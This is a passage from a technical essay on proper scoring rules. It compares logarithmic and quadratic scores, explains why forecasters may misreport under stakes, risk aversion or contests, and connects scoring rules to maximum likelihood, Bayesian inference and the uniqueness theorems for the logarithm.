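where the sum runs over all outcomes z, and h(y) is the rate at which H changes as p(y) increases. If H has a corner at p, several surfaces touch it there and any of them will do. Waghmare and Ziegel call H the entropy of the score. For the logarithmic score, H(p) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), which is the ordinary entropy, and h(y) = −log p(y) − 1. The sum in the formula then equals H(p) − 1, so everything cancels except −log p(y). For the quadratic score, H(p) = 1 − Σ p(z)² and h(y) = −2p(y), which gives 1 − 2p(y) + Σ p(z)². This is again Brier's sum of squares.

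The theorem covers all regular scores. With finitely many outcomes, a regular score can give an infinite penalty only when an outcome the forecaster called impossible occurs, as the logarithmic score does. The gap between the touching line and the curve is the expected loss from misreporting. For the logarithmic score, this loss is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, and for the quadratic score, it is the sum of squared differences between p and q. In Brier's example, saying 20% when it rained 30% of the time raised the penalty by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, from 0.42 to 0.44.

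As a loss, the proportional payment charges 1 minus the probability given to what happened. An honest forecaster expects to lose the same amount under this charge as under the quadratic score, so the two share the same curve H. But on the graph, the lines of the proportional charge cross the curve instead of just touching it, so a forecaster can bring their expected loss below the curve by exaggerating. The table gives the expected losses of someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain.

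| Reported chance of rain | Proportional charge | Quadratic score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.611 |
| 90% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.765 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.60 | infinite |

Any strictly concave curve gives a strictly proper score, so there are infinitely many such scores. Gneiting and Raftery also derive the spherical score, which pays p(y) divided by the square root of Σ p(z)². The logarithmic score is therefore only one of many that reward honesty, and singling it out takes a further requirement.

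The shape of the curve also gives the forecaster a reason to gather information. Suppose a forecaster would report a 50% chance of rain, for an expected logarithmic charge of 0.693. Looking at the radar would move their belief to either 90% or 10%, with equal chances, and reduce the expected charge to 0.325. They should look if it costs them less than the difference, 0.368. Because H is concave, information never raises an honest forecaster's expected charge.

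However, the amount a forecaster saves by looking at the radar depends on the score, and it may not match the information's value to the client. McCarthy wanted a payment that would make the forecaster run exactly the experiments the client would have run at the same cost. He proposed selling the forecaster the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment. A forecaster who owned the hay would look at the radar whenever the benefit to the hay justified the cost. McCarthy noted that this fails if the forecaster cannot afford to buy the business.

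### What honest reporting depends on

The proof shows that honesty minimises the expected score. Concluding that a particular forecaster will be honest also requires assuming that they have a belief, want only to minimise the expected score, are neutral to risk, are paid according to their own score rather than their rank, and cannot affect the outcome. The first four assumptions fail in ordinary ways, but forecasts that change the events they are about break the last one and raise enough problems to need separate treatment.

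A proper score rewards forecasters for reporting what they believe, but it does not by itself make their beliefs accurate. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts, and those that gave a probability of 80% or more came true only half the time. The forecasters may well have been honest but overconfident. Two exercises in the teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* show that someone with a mistaken belief still expects the best score from reporting it, but in the long run will score worse than someone whose belief is right. They can find this out only by keeping a record of their scores.

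Forecasters often want something besides a good score. Suppose an engineer believes that a town has a 40% chance of flooding, and her firm will win a contract for a flood barrier if she reports 50%. The town charges her $1,000 for each unit of the logarithmic score. She expects to pay $673 if she is honest and $693 if she exaggerates, so she gains by exaggerating if the contract is worth more than $20 to her. Under any score with a smooth curve, a small lie adds little to the expected charge, because a tangent line stays very close to the curve near the point where they meet. Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed paying experts who have a stake in the decision by a "compensation rule", which combines with that stake so that the total works like an ordinary scoring rule. To make this correction exact, the client must know what the expert stands to gain.

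A forecaster may value money more in some outcomes than in others. Suppose the forecaster is a farmer who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and needs each dollar twice as much if it stays dry. The farmer then minimises 0.7 times the charge for rain plus 0.6 (twice 0.3) times the charge for a dry day. A forecaster who valued money equally in both outcomes would choose the same report if they believed the chance of rain was 0.7/(0.7 + 0.6), or 54%. Under any strictly proper score, the farmer therefore reports 54%.

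The same arithmetic explains some odd behaviour on forecasting platforms. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) quotes a leading forecaster on a question about whether the US government would bring an antitrust suit against Apple, Amazon or Facebook within about four years. A "yes" could bring him points soon, but a "no" would come only years later, when he expected not to care about his score. If he gives no weight to his score after a "no", his best report is 100%, whatever he believes.

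Organisers can create this distortion by accident. Good Judgment Open, a public platform, averaged each forecaster's quadratic score over the time until a question closed. Suppose a question closes when an event happens, or after a year if it doesn't, and the event has a 10% chance of happening in the first two weeks and no chance after that. The forecast for those two weeks makes up the whole average if the event happens, but only 2/52 of it otherwise. The best report for the first two weeks is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52), or 74%, although the forecaster believes 10%. Sempere and Lawsen found that early forecasts on one such question, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, were too high in roughly the way this predicts, though they doubted that forecasters were doing it deliberately. Giving the two weeks the same weight whether or not the event happens would bring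 the best report back to 10%.

Even a proper scoring rule can distort which questions people answer. If a platform ranks forecasters by their average score, a good forecaster can expect a hard question to worsen their average. On a 0-to-1 Brier score, where lower is better, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip every question whose probability lies between 10% and 90% to protect that average, even when they know the probability exactly. Those are presumably the questions the platform's clients most want answered.

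### Risk aversion

Most people would take a sure $50 over an even chance of $100. For someone like this, minimising the expected charge is not the aim, because a large charge hurts more than in proportion to its size. Suppose a charge of L causes a forecaster displeasure of e^L. The logarithmic charge is −log p(y), so the displeasure is 1/p(y). With a belief of 0.7, the forecaster then wants to minimise

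0.7/p + 0.3/(1 − p)

An honest report gives 2.00, but a report of 60.4% gives 1.92, the lowest possible value. Reporting 60.4% raises the expected charge slightly, from 0.611 to 0.631, and raises the charge for a rainy day from 0.36 to 0.50. But it lowers the forecaster's largest possible charge, the one for a dry day, from 1.20 to 0.93.

In general, this forecaster reports the square root of the odds they believe. A belief of 99 to 1 becomes a report of about 10 to 1, or 91%. A client who knew this could square the reported odds to recover the belief, but attitudes to risk vary from person to person, and a client cannot infer them from a forecast. Lower stakes bring the report closer to the belief. If the client charged a tenth as much, the forecaster who believes 70% would report 68%, but would also have only a tenth of the incentive to check the radar.

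### Contests

Many tournaments give prizes only for the best scores, which gives even a risk-neutral forecaster a reason to misreport. Suppose two forecasters both believe there is a 70% chance of rain. The one with the better score on this question wins $100, and a coin toss settles ties. If both are honest, each wins half the time. If one reports 71% instead, that forecaster wins whenever it rains, which is 70% of the time. Misreporting raises the expected logarithmic charge by only about 0.0002, and the prize doesn't depend on that charge. The rival then has a reason to report 72%, and the two push each other up to 100%.

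With more rivals, a lower report can be the better choice. If ten others all report 100%, a forecaster who joins them has a one in eleven chance of the prize. Any lower report wins outright if the day stays dry, and the forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance of that. The organiser can't learn what anyone believes from the winning report in either contest.

Lichtendahl and Winkler analysed this kind of rivalry in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, and Sempere and Lawsen cite Lichtendahl for the proof in the case of two forecasters. Sempere and Lawsen also simulated a larger tournament, in which a forecaster who knew the true distributions competed against 30 others on five questions with numerical answers. This forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when reporting honestly, 16.2% when distorting one answer, and 17.3% when distorting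 two. The last two figures come from the best of many distortions they tried, so the true gains are probably a little smaller. With about ten questions, the incentive to distort a single answer was much smaller, because luck matters less in a longer contest.

An organiser with a single prize can avoid the problem by turning the contest into a lottery. With n forecasters and one question, give each of them a chance of winning equal to

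1/n + (average score of the others − own score) / 2n

using Brier's quadratic score. These chances add up to one, and none is negative because the score stays between 0 and 2. A forecaster cannot change the others' scores, so the only way to raise their own chance is to lower their own expected score, and the way to do that is to report what they believe. The lottery deals with risk aversion too. There are only two results, winning and not winning, and a cautious person wants the highest chance of winning just as much as a reckless one. The logarithmic score does not fit this scheme unless the organiser caps it, since an unlimited charge would push some chances below zero.

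The lottery still gives forecasters a reason to keep what they know from each other, because a rival's better score lowers their own chance of winning. Sempere and Lawsen found that eight of the top ten forecasters on the platform Metaculus had commented on no more than 16% of the questions they forecast. One of the ten reported commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money at stake.

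## Why the two arguments agree, and what each gains from the other

Gibbs' inequality has come up twice so far. It is the step that makes maximum likelihood converge to the true distribution, and it is the reason why the logarithmic score rewards honesty. Both times it is the same statement:

−Σ q(y) log q(y) ≤ −Σ q(y) log p(y)

with equality only if p equals q. If outcomes follow q, no prediction has a lower expected loss than q itself. The proof needs only two lists of probabilities that each add up to one, so it holds whatever the probabilities stand for. Waghmare and Ziegel first apply the inequality to a forecaster who believes q, and then reread q as the distribution of the data and p as a model. Hilfiker, Brack and Sterchi (2026), in *Strictly proper scoring rules for node selection tasks on graphs*, make the same switch in a paper about finding one node in a network, such as the person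 who started an epidemic.

The two arguments differ in who knows q and how freely they can choose p.

| | Fitting a model | Paying a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| q | The distribution that produces the data | The forecaster's belief |
| Who knows q | Nobody | Only the forecaster |
| p | A member of a chosen family | Any distribution at all |
| Expected loss | Estimated by averaging over a sample | Calculated by the forecaster from q |
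| Who or what minimises it | An algorithm | A person |
| Outcomes | Known before the choice of p | Unknown until after the report |
| If p = q | The estimate is correct | The report is honest |

A forecaster can make p equal to q by reporting what they believe, so the inequality completes the argument. A statistician has only a sample, and must also assume that q is in the family and that the average losses of all the family's members converge uniformly. Waghmare and Ziegel call propriety "the population counterpart of consistency", meaning that a strictly proper score would identify the truth if one could average over the whole distribution. Averaging over a sample may not identify it without the additional assumptions. For example, the laboratory that measured every object twice used the logarithmic score, which is strictly proper, but its estimate of the variance still converged to half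 the correct figure.

### Fitting a model with other scores

If propriety is all that the argument needs, other strictly proper scores should also work for fitting models. Dawid, Musio and Ventura (2014), in *Minimum Scoring Rule Inference*, develop this idea. They choose a proper score S and take the θ that minimises

S(p_θ, y₁) + … + S(p_θ, yₙ)

where p_θ is the distribution that the model gives for that θ. Maximum likelihood is the special case in which S is the logarithmic score.

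For the coin that landed heads 7 times in 10, the quadratic score totals 14(1 − θ)² + 6θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.7, the same estimate as before. The proportional charge from the hay farmer's example totals 7(1 − θ) + 3θ, which is lowest at θ = 1. The charge that gives a forecaster a reason to exaggerate therefore also produces an exaggerated estimate. More tosses would not help, since this estimate converges to 1 for any coin that favours heads.

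The consistency argument for likelihood applies to any strictly proper score. If the model is right, the expected score is lowest at the true θ, and under regularity conditions the estimate converges to it.

When each coin toss is recorded separately, the logarithmic and quadratic scores give the same estimate of θ, the probability of heads, because some θ matches any share of heads exactly. The estimates can differ when the coin is tossed in pairs and only the number of heads in each pair is recorded. If the tosses are independent, the probabilities of two, one and no heads are θ², 2θ(1 − θ) and (1 − θ)². With a true θ of 0.7, these are 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09. Both estimates converge to 0.7 as the number of pairs grows, but the quadratic score needs about 28% more pairs to reach the same precision.

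Now suppose the tosses in a pair influence each other, and the frequencies settle at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which no θ produces. Maximizing likelihood gives an estimate of 0.65, while optimizing the quadratic score gives 0.72. Propriety doesn't determine which estimate is better, because it only guarantees that the true distribution would score better than both.

Other scores also make standard errors harder to calculate. Even when the model is right, statisticians who choose another score generally need White's formula for misspecified models, whereas with likelihood the Fisher information is enough.

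Waghmare and Ziegel also present a theorem about models that predict y from x. A score is strictly proper if and only if, for every joint distribution of x and y, its expected value is lowest only when the model predicts the true distribution of y given x. Strict propriety is sufficient because it makes the true distribution the unique best prediction at each x, and therefore also on average over x. It is necessary because, if a score is not strictly proper, there is some distribution q for which a different distribution p has an expected score at least as good when y follows q. If y follows q whatever x is, a model that always predicts p then does at least as well as one that always predicts q.

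The theorem has two limits that matter for trained models. Inputs that never occur contribute nothing to the expected score, so a model can predict anything for them and still reach the minimum. The theorem also assumes that the model can give any prediction for any input. *TokenPB* (2026), a paper on robot control, includes this condition by claiming a unique minimum only "over all measurable functions", a far larger set than the functions one network can compute.

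Waghmare and Ziegel conclude that strictly proper scores are "in a certain sense" the only losses that can be used to estimate conditional distributions consistently. The qualification is necessary because their theorem covers only losses that average a separate score for each prediction. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) proposes a classifier loss that does not have this form, yet proves that only the true conditional distribution minimizes it.

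### Whether two justifications are better than one

Teachers often give both arguments for using cross-entropy. *DL101 Neural Network Outputs and Loss Functions* (2025) describes it in one sentence of its summary as the negative log-likelihood of the standard models for categories and as a strictly proper scoring rule. Both arguments rest on Gibbs' inequality, though readers could easily take them as independent. Their agreement therefore adds less support for cross-entropy than agreement between independent arguments would. Someone who already knows that the logarithmic score is strictly proper learns little from being told that maximum likelihood is consistent, except that the sample averages converge to their expectations.

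The agreement is also no reason to prefer the logarithmic score to the quadratic score, which rewards honesty too and gives consistent estimates under similar conditions. The same is true of every other strictly proper score that is smooth enough.

Recent machine learning papers illustrate this, sometimes without saying so. *Generative Cross-Entropy* says that strict propriety justifies cross-entropy "in the first place", then uses the same property to recommend a replacement. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) starts from cross-entropy, observes that any proper score could replace it, and obtains "a broad family of consistent objectives". *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites strict propriety as a strength of cross-entropy but adds that other strictly proper scores may suit some settings better, because cross-entropy has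 no upper limit and is very sensitive to small changes in the prediction.

*On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020), a study of how to combine economic forecasts, divides the two arguments between rival schools of statistics. It gives the logarithmic score a frequentist interpretation as a predictive likelihood and a Bayesian one as a strictly proper score. But the inequality holds for frequencies and beliefs alike, and so does its counterpart for the quadratic score. A frequentist and a Bayesian could therefore agree on either score, so the fact that both can accept the logarithmic score is little reason to prefer it.

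Both arguments are worth keeping because likelihood comes with a theory of efficiency and evidence, which scoring rules lack, and scoring rules come with a theory of what predictions are for, which is missing from likelihood.

### What likelihood gains

Likelihood is usually defined as the probability of the data if a certain θ were correct. When the model is misspecified, no θ is correct, and it is unclear why that probability matters. Treating −log p(y) as a score gives a reason, because the score measures how well a distribution predicted what happened, whether or not the distribution is true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) explains that the closer a model is to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence, the better it predicts on average under logarithmic loss. Maximum likelihood with a false model therefore searches the family for the distribution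 that predicts best under this score.

Bayesians have more need of such an answer. Their prior is supposed to say how probable it is that each θ is the true one, which makes no sense if they know that none is. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a solution that Bissiri, Holmes and Walker published in 2016. Let π be the prior and let ν be any distribution over θ that someone might adopt after seeing the data. Charge ν the sum of two terms:

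(average over ν of −log p(data | θ)) + D(ν‖π)

Suppose we choose a distribution ν over θ to minimise the sum of two terms. The first is the log loss on the data, averaged over ν, which is high if ν favours values of θ that predicted the data badly. The second is D(ν‖prior), which is high if ν is far from the prior. The sum equals D(ν‖posterior) plus a constant, where the posterior is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled to add up to one. By Gibbs' inequality, the sum is lowest when ν is the posterior. Bayes' rule therefore gives the best trade-off, as measured by this sum, between predicting the data and staying close to the prior, even if no θ is true.

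Jewson adds the condition "provided one agrees" that this sum is the right thing to minimise. Even then, the posterior can be overconfident. If a clerk recorded every toss twice, the posterior would be too narrow, just as the standard error was too small. Bayesian updating can also fail to find the best predictor in a misspecified family, which is the inconsistency that the 2014 paper's title refers to.

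The strongest objection comes from Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*. They accept the new meaning of likelihood but argue that it makes the Kullback-Leibler divergence a choice, and often a poor one. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a model gives it zero but is otherwise accurate. The model's expected logarithmic loss is infinite, but its total variation distance, the largest error in the probability it gives to any event, is only 0.001. Jewson and colleagues cite a theorem that if this distance is at most ε and the benefits of every possible result lie between 0 and 1, then acting on the model loses at most 2ε in expected benefit, or 0.002 in this example. A client choosing between medical treatments might accept this model, but selecting by maximum likelihood would replace it with even the worst rival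 that gave the event some probability.

They also think that misspecification undermines the likelihood principle. If the model is wrong, the data may contain information that its likelihood function leaves out, so two data sets with proportional likelihoods need not carry the same evidence. They propose choosing the divergence to suit the decision, as one already chooses a model and a prior. They concede that the logarithmic score's sensitivity to rare events is valuable when losses have no limit, as can happen when setting betting odds. Scores with an upper limit also need more data to overcome a badly chosen prior.

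I. J. Good's forecaster has to give a probability before the outcome is known, and this condition also matters when fitting models. Suppose the coin that gave 7 heads in 10 was in fact fair. On those ten tosses, the estimate of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.611, while the true probability, 0.5, has a loss of 0.693. By Gibbs' inequality, no forecast made in advance can have a lower expected loss than the true probability. The estimate has a lower loss here because the statistician chose it after seeing the tosses, and a loss on training data has the same flaw. On new tosses, the estimate's expected loss is 0.780, compared with 0.693 for the true probability.

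This is a reason to test models on data not used to fit them. Cross-validation does this with a single data set by fitting the model to one part, scoring its predictions for the rest, and repeating with other splits. Gneiting and Raftery show that one version, with random splits and a logarithmic score, corresponds to a proper scoring rule.

New data can still mislead if someone selects them by outcome. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated one forecaster with the best possible information and another who added 2.5 to each of the first's predictions. Over all cases, their average absolute errors were 0.64 and 2.51. Among the largest 5% of outcomes, the errors were 1.35 and 1.16, so the second forecaster appeared better. Journalists make this selection when, after a financial crash, they look for economists who predicted it. The inequality applies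 to expected losses over all possible outcomes, so it doesn't guarantee that an honest forecaster will score better when people judge only the forecasts of disasters that happened.

Finally, scoring rules provide alternatives when likelihood is impractical. A language model can compute its softmax because the sum has only tens of thousands of terms. An energy-based model of images assigns each possible image a positive number, and turning these numbers into probabilities requires dividing by their sum over all possible images, which nobody can compute. *Pseudo-Spherical Contrastive Divergence* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) trains such models with relatives of the spherical score. These scores stay the same when every number is multiplied by the same constant, so the sum isn't needed. In the paper's experiments, the method produced better images than conventional maximum likelihood training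 and was less sensitive to contaminated data.

Dawid and colleagues measured the same kind of sensitivity for a much simpler model. They drew samples of 30 from a normal distribution and calculated 95% confidence regions for its centre and spread. With clean data, the regions based on likelihood contained the true values 94% of the time. Those based on a version of the quadratic score for continuous outcomes did so 93% of the time, after a correction. When about 5% of the observations came from a distribution ten times as wide, the rate was 36% for likelihood and 94% for the quadratic score. Larger samples made the problem worse for likelihood, whose rate with the same contamination was 65% for samples of 10.

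These advantages matter only if the rival scoring rule is proper, and some popular ones are not. In medical studies, for example, researchers often know only that a patient was still alive when the study ended. Waghmare and Ziegel report that several scores designed for such data, including a version of the Brier score, are improper, which makes them unsuitable for fitting or evaluating models.

### What the scoring rule gains

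The theory of elicitation takes the forecaster's belief as given, but many forecasters get their probabilities by fitting a model. Fisher's efficiency result is useful to them whichever score the client pays by. If the model family contains the truth and the sample is large, likelihood gives the most precise estimate, and a more precise estimate lowers the expected charge under any smooth proper score. A forecaster predicting the pairs of tosses should therefore fit by likelihood even if the client pays by the quadratic score. Fitting by the quadratic score would increase the part of the expected charge that comes from estimation error by about 28%. If the family does not contain the truth, however, likelihood may converge to a member that does worse under the client's score.

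The likelihood argument also connects the logarithmic score to evidence. Raising e to the difference between two forecasters' total losses gives the ratio of the probabilities they assigned to the results, which Bayesians call a Bayes factor. A difference in quadratic scores can't be converted this way. Suppose one forecaster gives heads a probability of 50% on every toss, while another learns from the results and uses the number of heads so far plus one, divided by the number of tosses so far plus two. After seven heads in ten tosses, in any order, their total losses are 6.93 and 7.19. The difference before rounding is 0.254, and e raised to that power is 1.29, so the ten results were 1.29 times as probable under the first forecaster's predictions.

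The logarithmic and quadratic scores can differ widely when forecasts vary. For example, one forecaster might give a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 1% on Tuesday, while another gives 60% and 10%. If it rains on both days, the second forecaster gave Monday's rain 1.2 times the probability that the first did, and Tuesday's rain 10 times. The second forecaster's advantage is about 13 times as large on Tuesday as on Monday under the logarithmic score, but less than twice as large under the quadratic score.

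Lerch and colleagues use this connection to argue for comparing forecasters by the logarithmic score. Their argument rests on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which applies to tests between two fully specified hypotheses. Among tests with the same probability of wrongly rejecting the first hypothesis, the likelihood ratio test is the most powerful, meaning it is the most likely to reject the first hypothesis when the second is true. If the hypotheses are that one forecaster or the other has the right probabilities, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is the difference between their total logarithmic scores. A test based on that difference is therefore a likelihood ratio test, and no test based on another score can be more powerful.

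*Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022), a guide for actuaries and machine learning practitioners, points out that the lemma applies only if the test rejects a true first hypothesis with exactly the stated probability. In practice, analysts usually treat the average difference in scores as roughly normal, so the probability is only approximate. They also usually want to know which of two imperfect forecasters has the lower expected loss, and the lemma does not guarantee that the logarithmic score gives the most powerful test of that.

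## What singles out the logarithm among proper scores

Every strictly proper score gives forecasters a reason to report their true beliefs, and every smooth one can also fit a model. Preferring the logarithm therefore requires a further criterion, and there is little agreement on what it should be. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, found relatively little guidance on which rule is most appropriate. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, still saw no clear criterion for preferring one proper score to another. Only the logarithm satisfies some of the further requirements that have been proposed, but people can reasonably reject each of those requirements.

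### Charging only for what happened

A score is local if it depends only on the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred. The logarithmic score is local, but the quadratic score is not when there are three or more outcomes.

McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* illustrates the difference with a two-stage experiment. Someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and stops if it lands heads. If it lands tails, they roll a die, also of unknown bias, and see whether it shows a six. Amy gives 0.7 to heads, 0.1 to tails and a six, and 0.2 to tails and another number. Beatrice also gives 0.7 to heads but splits the rest equally, 0.15 and 0.15. If the coin lands heads, the quadratic penalty is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, although they agreed about the coin and nobody rolled the die. The logarithmic penalty is 0.357 for both.

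With at least three possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that is local, apart from changes of scale and added constants. The proof is short. Let f(x) be the charge when the forecast gave x to the outcome that occurred. Suppose a forecaster believes q₁, q₂ and q₃, and considers moving a tiny amount of probability, ε, from the second outcome to the first. The expected charge changes by about

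ε[q₁f′(q₁) − q₂f′(q₂)]

where f′ is the slope of f. If honesty is best, moving probability in either direction can't help, so the bracket must be zero:

q₁f′(q₁) = q₂f′(q₂)

This has to hold for every belief. The third outcome takes up whatever probability is left, so q₁ and q₂ can be any two positive numbers that add up to less than 1. Any two values of x between 0 and 1 can therefore be compared through a third, smaller one, and xf′(x) must be the same for all of them. If we call this common value −c, the slope of f is −c/x, and the only functions with that slope are

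f(x) = −c log x + constant

The constant c must be positive, since otherwise honesty would not minimise the expected charge.

With two outcomes, the argument fails because q₂ is always 1 − q₁. The condition then only links each probability to its complement, and many functions satisfy it, including (1 − x)², for which both sides equal −2q₁(1 − q₁). Any score for two outcomes is local, because the probability of one outcome determines the probability of the other.

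Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill proved the theorem in 1966, in work on scoring students who answer test questions with probabilities. José Bernardo proved a version for continuous outcomes in 1979, in which the added constant can differ from one outcome to another. The short proof assumes that f has a slope everywhere, which leaves open whether a local score with jumps or corners might also be strictly proper. McCutcheon showed that if f falls as the probability rises and there are three or more outcomes, strict propriety itself forces f to be smooth.

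McCutcheon also shows that this fails with two outcomes. One counterexample is a penalty of (1 − x)², where x is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome that occurred, plus 3 if x is less than 1/3, or plus 1 if x is between 1/3 and 2/3. The penalty jumps at 1/3 and 2/3, but honest reporting is still the only way to minimize its expected value.

### Reasons for and against locality

Besides Amy's complaint about the die, McCutcheon gives a second reason to want a local score, based on Bayes' theorem. An outcome supports one forecaster's probabilities over another's when the first forecaster gave it the higher probability. If the more accurate forecast is by definition the one that the outcome supports, accuracy depends only on the probability given to that outcome. Bernardo similarly argued that only the probability scientists attach to a small interval around the true value should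 count.

Gneiting and Raftery consider Bernardo's claim open to debate, and some atmospheric scientists have rejected it because a local score gives no credit for near misses. Suppose a river rises to 3 metres. One forecaster gave a 40% probability to 3 metres and 60% to 4 metres, while another gave 40% to 3 metres and 60% to 9 metres. The logarithmic score gives both forecasters a penalty of 0.916, though the first forecast would have been far more useful to someone building a flood wall.

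The continuous ranked probability score does distinguish between them. For every height, it takes the forecast probability that the river will stay at or below that height, subtracts 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't, and squares the difference. It then integrates these squares over all heights. The first forecaster's probabilities are off by 0.6 over a range of one metre, which gives a score of 0.36. The second's are off by 0.6 over six metres, which gives 2.16. A forecaster certain of 4 metres would score 1, the distance in metres from the actual height, but would receive an infinite penalty under the logarithmic score.

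This objection also applies to the quadratic score, which gives both flood forecasters a penalty of 0.72. To reward near misses, a score must therefore use some measure of distance between outcomes, as well as being non-local. Such a measure is available for river levels but not for most vocabularies. A scoring rule would need a number for each pair of words, not just a reader's sense that "mug" is closer to "cup" than "tractor" is.

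The philosopher James Joyce gave another reason to reject locality. He proposed that if two forecasts are equally inaccurate, their average should be more accurate than either. In support, he imagined a pill that randomly raises or lowers a belief, and argued that someone who cares about accuracy should refuse it. But when the outcome is heads, the logarithmic score gives the same penalty to (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and their average, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15).

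McCutcheon agrees when the pill changes the probability given to the outcome that happened. Someone who gave that outcome 0.1 has a loss of 2.303, and a random move to 0.09 or 0.11 raises the average loss to 2.308. But McCutcheon sees no reason to object to a pill that only moves probability between outcomes that did not happen, because it takes nobody closer to the truth or further from it. Joyce later treated the requirement as optional.

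The uniqueness result also depends on a strict definition of locality. For continuous outcomes, Waghmare and Ziegel describe a wider definition that also lets a score use the derivatives of the forecast density at the outcome. The Hyvärinen score, which uses the first two derivatives, is local in this sense and strictly proper for suitable densities. It stays the same when the density is multiplied by a constant, as do the relatives of the spherical score that Yu and colleagues used for images.

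### Adding up step by step

Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of rain on Saturday (A) and a 20% chance of rain on both days of the weekend (B). If it rains on Saturday, the chance of rain on both days becomes 0.2/0.5, or 40%. If it rains on both days, it must have rained on Saturday, so the probability of A given B is 1.

Both events occur. The forecaster's logarithmic loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.4 if we score A first and −log 0.2 − log 1 if we score B first, and both total 1.609. If we instead use the loss (1 − p)², which is half the quadratic score for two outcomes, scoring A first gives 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 and scoring B first gives 0.64 + 0 = 0.64. This loss depends on the order in which we score the events, even though the forecaster's beliefs and the weather are the same.

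Requiring the same total in any order leads directly to the logarithm. Let f(p) be the charge for an event that occurs after the forecaster gave it probability p, and let f(1) = 0, so that someone who was certain and right pays nothing. If B can't happen without A, then the probability of B is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Calling these last two x and y, we need

f(x) + f(y) = f(xy)

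The only solutions that fall steadily as the probability rises are multiples of −log. This argument doesn't require the score to reward honesty, and it works for yes-or-no questions, where the locality theorem doesn't apply.

The order of the questions can change which forecaster ranks first. McCutcheon compares forecasts of rain in New York and Tokyo by forecasters who treat the two cities as independent, in a case where it rains in both.

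| Chances given to New York and Tokyo | 1/3 and 4/5 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0.50 and 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 − p)² for each city, added | 0.484 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| (1 − p)² for "same weather in both", then for New York, added | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.480 |
| Quadratic score over all four combinations | 0.844 | 0.750 | 0.730 |
| Logarithmic score, by any of these methods | 1.322 | 1.386 | 1.347 |

The first forecaster comes second, first or last by the three quadratic methods, and first by all three logarithmic ones.

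A client can avoid this difficulty by fixing the questions and their order in advance. If each forecast is made after the earlier outcomes are known, and the client adds up the quadratic charges, honest forecasts minimize the expected charge at every step, so the total is strictly proper too. Daily weather forecasts, for example, have a natural order, and a whole month doesn't need to be scored as a single outcome. The case for additivity is strongest when the order is arbitrary or when the client cares about the probability of the whole sequence.

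### Evidence that accumulates

In statistics, the whole sequence often does matter, because statisticians compare models by the probability each gives to all the data. Philip Dawid showed in 1984 how to read this probability as a record of forecasts, each predicting one observation from the earlier ones, as a language model predicts each token in a text. He called this approach prequential, short for "predictive sequential".

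The forecaster who learned from the coin gave heads a probability of (heads so far + 1)/(tosses so far + 2), exactly as a Bayesian with a uniform prior on θ would. For seven heads and three tails in a particular order, averaging θ⁷(1 − θ)³ over the prior gives 1/1,320. Multiplying the probabilities the forecaster gave to the ten observed outcomes also gives 1/1,320, so the total loss is log 1,320, or 7.19.

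This is why the order of the heads and tails didn't affect that forecaster's loss. With the quadratic score, order can matter even in three tosses. The learner gives a probability of 1/12 both to two heads and then a tail and to a tail and then two heads, so the total logarithmic loss is 2.485 for each. But the sum of (1 − p)² is 0.924 for the first sequence and 0.944 for the second.

Dawid also connected this total to the loss of a model fitted to all the data at once. For a model with d parameters and n observations, the total loss of forecasts made in advance is approximately

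(loss with the best parameters) + (d/2) log n

in the sense that the ratio of the two tends to 1. For the ten tosses, this is 6.11 + 1.15 = 7.26, close to 7.19. The second term is the penalty in the Bayesian information criterion, a common method of choosing between models. It compensates for having chosen the parameters after seeing the data.

The difference between two forecasters' total logarithmic losses is the logarithm of the Bayes factor between them, which Good called the weight of evidence. Because the losses are additive, updating after every toss gives the same weight as waiting for all ten. Gneiting and Raftery suggest that one could replace each logarithmic term in the prequential sum with another proper score that suits the task better, though differences between such sums would no longer be weights of evidence.

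### An axiom that favours the quadratic score

The quadratic score also has a uniqueness theorem. Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, derived the score from four axioms. The logarithmic score satisfies three of them but fails the fourth, which Selten called neutrality. If one of two theories is right, neutrality requires the expected extra loss of the wrong theory to be the same whichever theory that is.

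If one of the two models that predicted "tea", "coffee" and "milk" is correct, predicting with the other adds an expected logarithmic loss of 0.092 or 0.085, depending on which model is correct. Under the quadratic score, the expected extra loss is 0.06 in both cases. Selten thought a fair score should treat the two theories equally, as the quadratic score does.

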